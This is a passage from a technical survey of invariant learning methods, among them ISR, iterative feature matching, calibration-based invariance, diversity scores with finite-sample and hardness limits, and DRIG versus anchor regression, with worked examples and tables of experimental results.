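1. In each environment, compute the covariance matrix of the inputs with label 1.
2. Choose two environments with different matrices and subtract one from the other.
3. Find the eigenvectors of the difference. Keep the d_c eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are closest to zero.
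4. Project the inputs onto them and fit a linear classifier by ERM.

In the model, the covariance matrix in environment e is σ_c²AAᵀ + σ_e²BBᵀ. The first term is the same everywhere, so it cancels in the subtraction:

Σ₁ − Σ₂ = (σ₁² − σ₂²)BBᵀ.

If v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, then BBᵀv = 0. Hence vᵀBBᵀv, the squared length of Bᵀv, is also zero, and v puts no weight on any spurious feature. Two environments are enough for any number of spurious dimensions, but no method can work with only one, because a single environment contains no evidence about which features change.

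A small constructed example has one invariant feature z_c, two spurious features s₁ and s₂, and three observed inputs:

x₁ = z_c + s₁

x₂ = s₁ + s₂

x₃ = s₂

Given the label, z_c has variance 1 in both environments. Each spurious feature has variance 3 in the first environment and 1 in the second. The table shows the first environment's covariance matrix minus the second's.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
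| x₁ | 4 − 2 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| x₂ | 3 − 1 = 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| x₃ | 0 − 0 = 0 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

The eigenvalues of the difference are 6, 2 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is proportional to (1, −1, 1), so the method keeps x₁ − x₂ + x₃, which equals z_c. No single input isolates z_c, because only x₁ contains it and x₁ also contains s₁.

This works because the variances of both spurious features change. If only s₁ changed, the difference would have 2 in the four cells for x₁ and x₂ and 0 elsewhere. Two eigenvalues would be zero, and x₃, which is purely spurious, would be wrongly identified as invariant. In general, let C₁ and C₂ be the covariance matrices of the spurious features in the two environments. The subtraction gives B(C₁ − C₂)Bᵀ, which reveals the whole spurious subspace only if C₁ − C₂ is invertible. Under the scalar noise model, C₁ − C₂ is invertible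 whenever σ₁ and σ₂ differ. Under a feature-specific change, it is invertible if every variance changes, even if some rise while others fall.

### More classes, and numerical labels

Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, extend ISR-Mean to k classes. ISR-Multiclass applies PCA to the means of each class separately, then combines the directions it finds into one spurious subspace and removes it. Each class contributes E − 1 directions, so (E − 1)k must be at least d_s. The method therefore requires at least ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 environments, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For example, with five spurious dimensions, it requires three environments if there are three classes and two if there are five.

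Having more classes reduces the number of environments needed only if the classes' means move in different directions. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the two classes have exactly opposite means, so the second class adds no new directions. Without that symmetry, about half as many environments would be enough.

For numerical labels there are no classes to average over, so ISR-Regression applies PCA to the overall mean input of each environment. It needs d_s + 1 environments. Its model assumes that the invariant features determine the label exactly through a linear formula, and that the spurious features are environment-specific functions of the invariant ones. The theorem guarantees that ISR-Regression recovers the right subspace, but this gives it no advantage over ERM. With unlimited data, ERM also finds the invariant predictor, because under the theorem's conditions no other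 predictor fits the label exactly in every environment.

### Matching covariances in rounds

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) allow more complicated spurious noise in *Iterative Feature Matching*. In their model, each environment's spurious covariance matrix is an arbitrary matrix plus a random one, G_eG_eᵀ, where the entries of G_e are independent standard normal draws. The spurious means can be anything. Given the label, the invariant features have the same mean and covariance in every environment.

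Their algorithm splits the environments into separate groups. In the first group, it looks for the largest set of orthogonal directions in which the inputs' second moments, given the label, match across all the group's environments. It projects the inputs onto these directions and repeats the search with the second group. It stops when only d_c directions are left, then fits a classifier by ERM.

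The invariant directions always match, so they remain after every round. A spurious direction can match by coincidence within one group of environments, but a set of k spurious directions is very unlikely to match in many more than d_s/k environments. A small group is therefore enough to remove at least half of the remaining spurious dimensions. The random matrices in the next group are independent of the directions that remain, so the same argument applies again. Starting from 1,024 spurious dimensions, about ten halvings leave one. Chen and colleagues state that the number of environments grows with log d_s, although this ignores further logarithmic factors in the size of each group.

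ERM and IRM don't benefit from the random covariances. Chen and colleagues prove that a purely spurious predictor can still satisfy IRM's constraint when there are at most d_s environments and the mean vectors are linearly independent. They also give cases where any linear classifier with high enough accuracy in every training environment is wrong at least half the time once the spurious means reverse.

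In an appendix, Chen and colleagues show that two environments, fewer than the logarithmic count, are enough to recover the invariant predictor under these assumptions. Their algorithm subtracts two class covariance matrices, much as ISR-Cov does. They call it "extremely brittle" because it relies on the exact data model. They mainly aim to explain why feature matching works, since practitioners already use it with neural networks. CORAL, for example, penalizes differences between environments in the means and covariances of a network's features.

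In their simulation with 3 invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, the iterative method had the highest accuracy for a given number of environments. The method doesn't carry over directly to images, where matching without labels wouldn't produce features useful for classification. Chen and colleagues therefore tested variants of CORAL on MNIST digits with an added row of noise that predicted the label in training. A three-layer network had a test accuracy of 56.0% with ERM and 65.2% with CORAL on the last layer. Matching at every layer gave 75.5% with separate groups of environments and 77.9% with all environments at once. Chen and colleagues chose every method's settings by test accuracy, so all these figures are optimistic. The results support matching at several layers, but using separate groups, which the proof requires, did not help here.

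### Calibration in every environment

A classifier is calibrated if the label is 1 in 90% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 90%, and similarly for every other probability. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) requires this in each training environment separately. If 85% of the patients given a 90% probability of illness are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the prediction probably relies on something that differs between the hospitals. Up to a transformation of the output, calibration in every environment is the full IRM constraint applied to the classifier's output, which is stronger than the IRMv1 check.

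In their Gaussian model, the means μᵢ and covariance matrices Σᵢ of the spurious features can differ freely between environments. With more than 2d_s environments in general position, a linear classifier that is calibrated in all of them must give every spurious feature zero weight.

The required number of environments is higher than IRM's d_s + 1 because the covariance matrices are less restricted. A calibrated classifier can use spurious features only if, for some vector u, the vectors Σᵢu + μᵢ from all the environments lie in one hyperplane. For a fixed u, d_s + 1 environments normally rule this out. But u has d_s free coordinates, so ruling it out for every u can take d_s more environments.

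Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. A classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the overall frequency of the label is calibrated in every environment with that frequency. Wald and colleagues therefore combine the calibration requirement with an ordinary training loss.

The table compares the guarantees, all of which assume unlimited data from each environment.

| Method | What must vary | Environments needed | Main assumption |
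|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Spurious class means | d_s + 1 | Linear mixture, and an exact solution of the constrained problem |
| ISR-Mean | Spurious class means | d_s + 1 | Linear mixture; invariant class means stay fixed |
| ISR-Cov | Spurious noise variance | 2 | One variance for all spurious features; invariant covariance stays fixed |
| ISR-Multiclass | Spurious means within each class | ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 | Different classes reveal different directions |
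| ISR-Regression | Overall spurious means | d_s + 1 | Label is an exact linear function of the invariant features |
| Iterative feature matching | Spurious covariance matrices | Order of log d_s | Independent random part in each environment's matrix |
| Calibration (classification) | Spurious means and covariance matrices | 2d_s + 1 | Exact calibration in every environment |

ISR and iterative feature matching also need the number of invariant dimensions. With unlimited data, ISR could get this number by counting the zero eigenvalues, but in practice the user has to choose it.

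### How ISR did in experiments

Wang and colleagues first tested ISR on artificial data with five invariant and five spurious dimensions, using 2 to 10 environments with 10,000 examples each. At test time, they shuffled the spurious features among the examples. When the spurious means varied across environments and all noise variances were equal, ISR-Mean matched the ideal invariant predictor once it had more than five environments, as the theorem predicts, while IRMv1 needed more environments. When they also let the spurious noise differ between environments, ISR-Cov matched the ideal predictor with two environments, and the other methods did about as well as before.

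In tests with real images and text, they applied ISR to the features from a trained network's hidden layers and replaced the network's final layer with the classifier ISR produced. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA, where gender predicts whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and MultiNLI, where negation words predict that two sentences contradict each other. They trained the networks with ERM or GroupDRO, which minimizes the error in the worst group. The table gives the accuracy in the worst group.

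| Dataset and training | Original | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| Waterbirds, GroupDRO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| CelebA, ERM | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| CelebA, GroupDRO | 88.2% | 91.0% | 90.4% |
| MultiNLI, ERM | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |
| MultiNLI, GroupDRO | 78.4% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

ISR helped ERM-trained networks a lot, but they remained well behind networks trained with GroupDRO alone. Adding ISR to GroupDRO produced small gains, except on Waterbirds, where ISR-Mean slightly lowered the result. On CelebA, ISR-Cov reduced the ERM network's average accuracy from 95.1% to 90.1%.

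In these tests, each value of the spurious attribute counted as an environment, so water backgrounds formed one and land backgrounds the other. The difference between the environments' class means therefore directly estimated the background's effect on the features. Environments split this way are more informative than two hospitals or countries that each contain a mixture of backgrounds, but they require the spurious attribute to be identified and labeled, as GroupDRO does. ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% accuracy in the worst group with environment labels for only 10% of the Waterbirds training images.

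On Waterbirds features from CLIP, a pre-trained image and text model, ISR-Mean raised worst-group accuracy from 53.0% to 71.8%, while ISR-Cov raised it only to 55.8%. Reweighting the training examples gave 82.5% without ISR and 85.1% with ISR-Mean. ISR-Cov has the stronger theoretical guarantee, but it does not reliably outperform ISR-Mean on a network's features, which need not follow the Gaussian model.

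Wang and colleagues tested ISR-Multiclass, the extension to several classes, on a ten-digit version of Coloured MNIST in which each digit usually has its own colour in training and a random colour at test. It raised the average accuracy of an ERM network from 58.2% to 78.5%, and that of an IRM network from 73.9% to 82.0%. An ideal model gets 99.0%, so probably either much of the dependence on colour remained or the projection also removed useful information about shape.

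### When covariances match or invariant features move

If two environments have the same class covariances, subtracting one from the other gives zero, and ISR-Cov cannot identify the spurious directions. With finite data, the subtraction leaves only sampling noise, and the method picks its directions from that noise. Nearly equal covariances cause the same problem to a lesser degree. Wang and colleagues therefore use a version that combines the subspaces from several pairs of environments. ISR-Mean is unaffected by equal covariances, but it needs d_s + 1 environments.

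ISR-Cov can let spurious features into the predictor if the variance of the invariant features changes between environments. In the three-input example, suppose the variance of z_c is 2 in the first environment and 1 in the second. The top-left cell of the covariance difference becomes 3, and the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.25 instead of 0. The method then keeps a direction proportional to z_c − 0.37s₁ + 0.20s₂, so both spurious features enter the predictor. ISR-Mean has the same weakness if the class means of the invariant features move, because it keeps the directions that moved least, which may be spurious.

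This can happen even when a feature's relation to the label is stable, just as MRI rejects the shape predictor in Coloured MNIST when the mix of digits changes. In an example from Wald and colleagues, smoking is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others, but its effect on lung cancer is the same everywhere. ISR-Mean would treat smoking as spurious, while a predictor that uses it can satisfy IRM's constraint.

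Wald and colleagues prove a result for linear regression that covers this case. The causes of the label can have a different mean and covariance in each environment, as long as their effect on the label stays the same. The spurious features are effects of the label whose strength and noise vary. With d_c now the number of causes, a regressor whose predicted means and variances are calibrated in more than max(d_c + 2, d_s) environments must give the causes their true weights and the spurious features zero weight. The result requires that the data include all the relevant causes and that the environment never affect the label directly.

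## Why one diversity score can mislead: invariant subspace recovery with finite data

The guarantees for ISR, IRM and calibration assume unlimited data, so a spurious direction counts as revealed even if it barely changes between environments. With finite data, sampling noise can hide a change that small. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study how much environments must differ and how many examples are needed to recover the invariant subspace, and whether a fast algorithm can do it. They summarize the differences between environments in one diversity score, which can be high even when one spurious direction hardly changes.

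### A score and a matrix

In their main model, k of the d feature directions are invariant and the other d − k are spurious. The label is Y = wᵀX_inv + ε, where w has length 1 and the invariant features X_inv are independent standard normals. Each spurious feature is an environment-specific multiple of the label plus noise:

X_sp = a_e Y + η

The noise η is also standard normal. The vector a_e has one coefficient for each spurious feature, and nothing else differs between environments.

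In this model, the diversity score Δ is the largest difference between two environments in any one coefficient. (Zhou and colleagues write it as γ.) The environment-difference matrix adds up the differences over all pairs of environments:

F = Σ (a_e − a_e′)(a_e − a_e′)ᵀ

For a unit vector b, bᵀFb is the sum of the squared changes in the coefficient along b. The smallest eigenvalue of F is therefore this sum for the spurious direction that changes least, while Δ depends only on the feature that changes most.

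### When the environments determine the subspace

A candidate subspace passes the invariance criterion if the distribution of the label given the projected features is the same in every environment. If F has full rank, every spurious direction has different coefficients in at least two environments. Zhou and colleagues prove that in this case, generically, only the true invariant subspace passes.

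The word "generically" excludes coincidences in which a coefficient changes but the label's distribution given the feature does not. Partial coincidences do occur, as in an example that Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, take from earlier work. The label has variance 1, and a spurious feature equals the label times a coefficient, plus noise with variance 1. The coefficient is 0.5 in one environment and 2 in the other. The best weight on this feature is 0.4 in both environments, so the feature satisfies IRM's constraint. The remaining variance of the label is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, so the feature fails the full criterion.

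Zhou and colleagues prove that a full coincidence has probability zero for any one candidate, but there are infinitely many candidates. In this model, a direct calculation covers them all. For k = 1, the covariance between the label and a candidate direction with spurious part b is a constant plus Var(Y) · bᵀa_e. The variance the direction explains is its best weight times this covariance. If both the weight and the explained variance are the same in two environments, the covariance must be the same too, and so must bᵀa_e. (If the weight is zero, the covariance is zero in both.) A longer calculation gives the same result for larger k.

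The differences between |E| environments span at most |E| − 1 directions, so F can have full rank only with at least d − k + 1 environments. Wang and colleagues need the same number for ISR-Mean. With fewer, some spurious direction has the same coefficient in every environment, and replacing an invariant direction with it gives another subspace that passes. If all the coefficients are the same, every environment has the same joint distribution of features and labels. Every subspace then passes, and more data from these environments cannot identify the invariant one.

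Fewer environments can be enough if the method only selects individual features. In the earlier example with spurious class means of (2, 0) and (1, 1), only the sum of the two spurious features looks invariant, and such a method never tests that sum.

### The same score with different weak directions

In an example with three environments, the coefficients are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0.1). The first feature's coefficient has a range of 2, so Δ² is 4. The three differences are (2, 0), (1, −0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and their outer products sum to F = diag(6, 0.02). Δ² therefore overstates the change in the weakest direction, 0.02, by a factor of 200. The table compares this case with three others.

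| Coefficients in the three environments | Δ² | Diagonal of F | Off-diagonal entry | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0.1) | 4 | 6, 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| (1, 1), (−1, 1), (0, 1.1) | 4 | 6, 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71), (−0.07, 0.07) | 2 | 3.01, 3.01 | 2.99 | 0.02 |
| (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1.73) | 4 | 6, 6 | 0 | 6 |

The first and last rows have the same score, although the weakest direction changes 300 times as much in the last.

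The second row is the most dangerous for a predictor. Its second feature has coefficients of 1, 1 and 1.1, so it predicts the label well and looks stable. If the label's variance is 2, the feature's correlation with the label is 0.816 in two environments and 0.841 in the third. With 1,000 examples per environment, the standard error of that difference is about 0.014, so the change is hard to distinguish from noise. But the training data don't rule out a coefficient of −1 at test.

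The third row is the first row rotated by 45 degrees. Both features change a lot, so even a separate score for each feature would look reassuring. The difference between the two features still hardly changes, and only the off-diagonal entry of F shows this. The rotation also halves Δ², because Δ depends on the choice of coordinates, but it leaves the problem and the eigenvalues of F unchanged.

### How many examples this takes

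Zhou and colleagues derive a critical number of examples per environment:

n* = C · k(d − k) / (|E|Δ²)

The product k(d − k) is the number of parameters needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. C depends on the noise and on how evenly the environments vary the spurious directions. With more than 2n* examples per environment, some estimator has an expected squared error of at most a constant times n*/n. With fewer than n*/2 examples, every estimator has an error above a fixed constant for some distribution in the model. Halving Δ quadruples the threshold n*.

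The formula requires the smallest eigenvalue of F to be at least a fixed fraction of Δ². Zhou and colleagues note that the smallest eigenvalue controls the error in general, and that Δ² can replace it only under this condition. In the first row of the table, if the estimate based on the score were 100 examples per environment, finding the weakest direction could take about 20,000.

Such comparisons are fair only when the number of environments is fixed. Because F is a sum over pairs, splitting each environment into two identical halves multiplies F by four, even though it adds no information. The theorem also assumes, without proof, that the invariance criterion gets steadily worse as a candidate moves away from the true subspace. It describes the error once the problem is well behaved, but does not establish when the problem is well behaved.

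### Environments can fail in two ways

F measures whether the environments expose spurious directions, but the environments may also need to reveal when an invariant feature is missing. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) treats these as two separate conditions for methods that select sets of features. The first is that every set containing an effect of the label gives different predictions in at least two environments. The second is that every set omitting a cause of the label does too. Either condition can hold without the other. When both hold, the sets that give the same predictions in every environment are exactly those with all the causes and no effects, and the smallest of these is the set of causes.

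In the model of Zhou and colleagues, the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, so comparing environments cannot show that one is missing. Their method avoids this problem because it is given k, the dimension of the invariant subspace. If the user guesses k too low, many smaller subspaces of the invariant subspace pass the invariance test equally well.

Patel also finds that testing invariance on finite data is difficult. To be detected, sets that fail the invariance criterion must fail it by more than the estimation error, much as the smallest eigenvalue of F must be large enough. Two natural tests with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly rejected invariant sets 49% and 100% of the time. The test Patel chose did better, but its error rate was still above 5%.

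### Enough data but too much computation

Searching through all candidates can be impossible even with plenty of data. Choosing 20 invariant features from 100 means comparing about 5 × 10²⁰ sets. A faster method may exist, but researchers suspect that some problems have none.

The standard example is the planted clique problem. In a random network of m points, each pair is linked with probability ½, except that all members of one hidden group are linked to each other. According to *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), the group can in principle be found once it has slightly more than 2 log₂ m members, but known fast algorithms start to work at about √m members. For a million points, these sizes are about 40 and 1,000.

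In *Sparse CCA*, Gao, Ma and Zhou (2014) use the assumed hardness of this problem to show that fast algorithms need extra data to find a few variables in one set that vary with a few in another. This result motivates the one by Zhou and colleagues but does not imply it, because Zhou and colleagues predict a single number, and reducing one of the two sets to a single number can make the problem easy. For example, if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, averaging the product of each feature and the label is enough to find the relevant features.

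Zhou and colleagues therefore assume the hardness directly. They assume there is a source of features Z and labels Y in which Y depends on Z only through one hidden combination of a few features. They also assume that an exhaustive search can find this combination from a moderate number of examples, but that no polynomial-time algorithm can (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). They turn this source into a problem with several environments by adding one spurious feature, a multiple of Y plus noise, with a different multiple in each environment. The hidden combination is now the invariant direction. Any polynomial-time algorithm that found it would also solve the original problem, which contradicts the assumption. The construction needs only two environments, and Δ can be large.

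The difficulty in this construction comes mainly from finding a good predictor among the stable features, which is just as hard in a single environment. The spurious correlation adds little difficulty, because the added feature's covariance with the label changes between environments, which makes it easy to detect. All the other features keep the same relation to the label, so F has rank one and many useless directions pass the invariance criterion. Zhou and colleagues single out the hidden direction by also scoring how well each direction predicts. The theorem shows that a stable predictor can be hard to find, but leaves open whether removing an unstable feature is hard.

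Gu and colleagues give stronger evidence that invariance itself can be hard to find. They ask whether any set of features has the same nonzero least-squares weights in two environments. This problem is NP-hard even with the exact covariances, so most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, although fitting least squares to a given set of features is easy. The problem remains hard when the data identify the best invariant set, and when every other set gives clearly different predictions in the two environments. Strong diversity therefore does not guarantee fast computation. But NP-hardness concerns the worst possible inputs, and typical datasets may be much easier.

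### Structure that makes the search easier

Zhou and colleagues list four kinds of structure that can make recovery efficient:

- **Sparsity.** If the invariant subspace involves only a few of the original features, the learner can search over small sets. The number of sets still grows quickly with their size, and the hidden direction in the hardness result is itself sparse, so the sets have to be very small.
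- **A spectral gap.** If a matrix that compares environments has clearly different eigenvalues for invariant and spurious directions, an eigenvalue decomposition can separate them, as in ISR-Cov.
- **Visible changes in simple statistics.** If every spurious feature's correlation with the label varies clearly more than any invariant feature's, the learner can screen the features one at a time. The number of examples this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Screening would miss the stable combination in the third row of the table.
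- **No correlation between invariant and spurious features within an environment.** The learner can then test features separately. This fails in the main model whenever a spurious coefficient is nonzero, because the feature then depends on the label and so on the invariant features.

When none of these structures is present, faster exact search can still help. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) selects features whose least-squares weights and prediction errors are both constant across environments. Requiring constant errors also excludes the misleading feature with a weight of 0.4. The paper's solver discards large groups of candidate sets without examining each one, and it can certify how close its solution is to the best one, but it may still take exponential time in the worst case.

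They also provide a test for environments that are not diverse enough to identify every cause. For each feature, it finds the most nearly invariant set that excludes that feature. If even this set is clearly not invariant, the feature must be a cause. In their simulations, the test found more causes than earlier methods while keeping false discoveries under control.

### Simulations of feature selection

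Zhou and colleagues used artificial data to test the effects of diversity and computation. The data had four environments and 20 features, four of which were invariant. The best polynomial-time method they tried needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. With the data held fixed, accuracy rose steadily from simple screening to greedy search, then beam search, then exhaustive search.

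There are only 4,845 ways to choose four features from 20, so exhaustive search took little computation here. The comparison is with particular algorithms, on data that do not come from the construction in the hardness theorem, so a better fast algorithm might match exhaustive search.

The next table shows the share of invariant features among those selected when one condition changes.

| Change | Before | After |
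|---|---|---|
| Δ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Examples from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Invariant features from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Picking four of the 20 features at random would give 0.20 on average, so selection at Δ = 0.1 was no better than chance. Raising Δ to 0.6 lowers the theoretical threshold by a factor of 36, which fits the large improvement. But the simulations do not test the threshold theorem, because with 16 spurious features F would need 17 environments for full rank, and four environments give it a rank of at most three. Selection could still succeed because the methods only had to choose among individual features, not combinations of them.

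### Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds

On Coloured MNIST, Zhou and colleagues used the difference between the training environments' flip probabilities as Δ. At Δ = 0.4 with 500 training images, test accuracy was 72.0% for IRM, 69.0% for ERM and 82.0% for a network trained on greyscale images. With 2,000 images, it was 91.0% for IRM, 90.0% for ERM and 93.0% for the greyscale network. These accuracies are too high for the original dataset, which has 25% label noise, so the labels were apparently cleaner.

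The next table gives the accuracy in the worst group for settings that Zhou and colleagues call low and high diversity.

| Dataset | ERM, low → high | IRM, low → high | GroupDRO, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 54% → 76% | 61% → 84% | not reported |
| CelebA | 76% → 89% | 82% → 90% | 85% → 91% |
| Waterbirds | 68% → 84% | 74% → 86% | 79% → 87% |

For CelebA and Waterbirds, "low diversity" means the environments share a spurious bias of 0.9, and "high diversity" means they share a bias of 0. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a proxy for differences between environments. Lowering the bias weakens the spurious correlation in the pooled data, so even ERM, which ignores environments, should improve. It did, by 13 and 16 points, and came within three points of GroupDRO. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether more diverse environments help a method find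 invariant features.

Coloured MNIST has a similar problem. If the high setting (Δ = 0.8) uses two equally large training environments, their average flip probability must be between 0.4 and 0.6, so colour is almost useless in the pooled data. A cleaner experiment would keep the average flip probability fixed while varying the difference between environments. In the low setting (Δ = 0), the environments are identical, yet IRM beat ERM by seven points. That advantage must come from something other than information about which features change, perhaps from the penalty's general effect on training.

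Finite data can also make a method fail when the groups are known, if the network is large. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show waterbirds on land. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks with ERM that classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training images correctly. Their worst-group test accuracy was 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. GroupDRO with the same settings raised accuracy on Waterbirds to 76.9% but left it unchanged on CelebA, because a network that fits every training image leaves almost no error for GroupDRO to reduce. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, GroupDRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA.

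### A diagnostic with its own blind spots

For real data, Zhou and colleagues recommend first training an ERM network, then measuring the range of the correlation between each learned feature and the label across environments, and taking the median of these ranges. If the median is low, they advise collecting more diverse environments before more examples. The median was higher in the high-diversity setting on all three datasets, rising from 0.22 to 0.42 on Waterbirds. But the bias also differed between the settings, so this does not show that the median predicts when invariant learning will work.

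A low value can also mean that training has already removed the spurious feature. As IRM trained on Coloured MNIST, the median for the features it learned fell from 0.040 to 0.011, while worst-group accuracy rose from 71% to 84%. The diagnostic therefore uses features from ERM. Even with ERM features, the median can be near zero when every spurious feature varies strongly, if most features are invariant. It can also be high when some combination of spurious features never changes, because the diagnostic measures each feature separately.

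## Covariance changes: robustness from noise that differs between environments

Anchor regression uses only differences between the environments' means to determine which shifts to guard against. But environments often differ in their variances too, for instance when one hospital's instruments are noisier than another's. Shen and colleagues' method, DRIG, uses differences in both means and variances.

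### A least-disturbed environment

DRIG's model is a linear system like the one for anchor regression, with noise terms for the features and the label that include the effects of hidden causes. But in DRIG's model, an environment can change the whole joint distribution of these noise terms, not only their means. For example, it can rescale the existing noise instead of adding a shift.

Let Sₑ be the matrix of second moments of all the noise terms in environment e. DRIG assumes that one environment, numbered 0, is the least disturbed:

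S₀ ⪯ Sₑ for every e.

This means that every weighted combination of the noises has its smallest mean square in environment 0, the reference, which in a laboratory might be the untreated cells. The assumption is testable because it holds exactly when the second moments of the observed features and label have the same ordering.

Let Rₑ(β) be the expected squared error of the weights β in environment e, and wₑ the environment's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. DRIG minimizes

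R₀(β) + γ Σₑ wₑ[Rₑ(β) − R₀(β)],

which is the error in the reference plus γ times the average excess error elsewhere.

At γ = 0, this is least squares on the reference environment alone. (In anchor regression, γ = 0 instead means partialling out the anchor.) At γ = 1, the R₀ terms cancel and the result is ERM. When γ > 1, excess errors get more weight than in the pooled data.

As γ goes to infinity, DRIG minimizes the average excess error and breaks ties by choosing the predictor with the lowest error in the reference. At the minimum, the gradient of the average excess with respect to the weights is zero, so the average error and the reference error have the same gradient. The "invariant gradients" in the method's full name are these equal gradients.

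With two environments, the limit solves

(G₁ − G₀)β = Z₁ − Z₀,

where Gₑ is E[XXᵀ] and Zₑ is E[XY] in environment e. If only the features shift, as in the additive-shift model, then Zₑ = Gₑβ∗ + Σηξ. The last term is the same in both environments and cancels, so the solution is β∗ if G₁ − G₀ is invertible. Two environments can therefore identify any number of causal weights. Anchor regression needs at least as many environments as there are features, because each difference in means gives only one equation.

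### The shift matrix

As in anchor regression, the residual is a linear combination cᵀε of the noises, with the same c in every environment, so Rₑ(β) = cᵀSₑc. DRIG's objective is then

cᵀ[S₀ + γ Σₑ wₑ(Sₑ − S₀)]c.

This is the largest expected error over all test noises whose second-moment matrix is at most the matrix in square brackets. To compare it with anchor regression, let μₑ and Vₑ be the mean and covariance matrix of the noise in environment e, with a mean of zero in the reference. The two methods allow the second moments to exceed those of the reference by

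DRIG: γ Σₑ wₑ(Vₑ − V₀ + μₑμₑᵀ)

Anchor regression: γ Σₑ wₑμₑμₑᵀ + Σₑ wₑ(Vₑ − V₀).

Anchor regression thus protects against mean shifts enlarged according to γ. It protects against covariance changes only at their average size in training, whereas DRIG protects against enlarged changes in both. If only the means differ between environments, the two methods are identical.

A one-feature example from Shen and colleagues, with a causal weight of 2, shows the difference this makes. The reference environment has no shift. In the other training environment, the shift has a second moment of 1.25, mostly from its variance. The table gives the expected squared error for test shifts with different second moments.

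| Predictor (weight on X) | No shift | 1.25 | 3.125 | 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares in the reference (2.50) | 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.53 | 3.88 |
| ERM (2.31) | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 1.97 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 (2.24) | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| DRIG, γ = 5 (2.12) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Causal weight (2.00) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With γ = 5, DRIG covers shifts with a second moment of up to 3.125. Its error stays below that of the causal weight until the second moment reaches 7.25, nearly six times the value in the disturbed training environment. Anchor regression has a slightly lower error than DRIG for a shift of the size seen in training, but its error grows much faster as shifts get larger.

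In a second example, the disturbed environment also shifts the label. The second moments of the shift are 1.25 for the feature and 0.06 for the label, and the average product of the two shifts is 0.15. DRIG's limit is now 2 + 0.15/1.25 = 2.12, which differs from the causal weight of 2. But if the test shift is a larger version of the same pattern, this limit's error eventually grows 30% more slowly than the causal weight's, because DRIG uses the tendency of the feature and label to shift together.

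A larger γ also requires more data. Shen and colleagues prove a finite-sample bound on the error in estimating the worst-case risk. The bound includes the factor γ√(p/n), where p is the number of features and n is the size of the smallest environment.

### Two environments with equal means

The constructed example from the start, with two equally informative spurious features, shows what anchor regression does not capture. Suppose the reference environment has no shift, and a second, equally weighted environment adds a shift with mean 0 and variance 1 to each feature. The two shifts are either always equal or always opposite. At test time, the shifts follow the same pattern but have variance 4.

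All the means are zero in both environments, so anchor regression has no mean shift to enlarge and gives the same predictor as ERM for every γ. DRIG uses the difference between the two covariance matrices, and γ = 8 scales the average training shift to exactly match the test shift.

| Pattern of the shifts | ERM, or anchor regression with any γ | DRIG, γ = 8 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features move together | 1.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
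| They move oppositely | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

DRIG cuts both weights to 0.067 when the features move together but leaves them at 0.6 when they move oppositely, because the shifts then cancel in the sum of the features. Each feature's variance changes by the same amount in both cases, so the difference in DRIG's weights comes only from the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix. ISR-Cov also uses changes in covariance, subtracting class covariances to find invariant directions, but it removes the directions that vary.

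Here the covariance difference has rank one, so DRIG protects against shifts in only one direction. If the second environment adds some independent noise to every variable, the difference has full rank and DRIG protects against shifts in all directions. If it adds noise only to the first feature, DRIG does not protect against shifts in the second feature unless another environment adds noise there.

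DRIG learns the shape of the permitted shifts, including their correlations, but γ is a single number that scales the whole shape. Suppose the second environment instead adds independent noise with variance 4 to the first feature and variance 1 to the second. The average training shift is then diag(2, 0.5). If only the second feature shifts at test, with variance 8, covering that shift requires γ = 16. DRIG then also protects against a variance of 32 in the first feature, which didn't shift at all. The best γ for this test environment is about 12, which gives an error of 0.94, although 0.60 was possible.

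### When no environment is least disturbed

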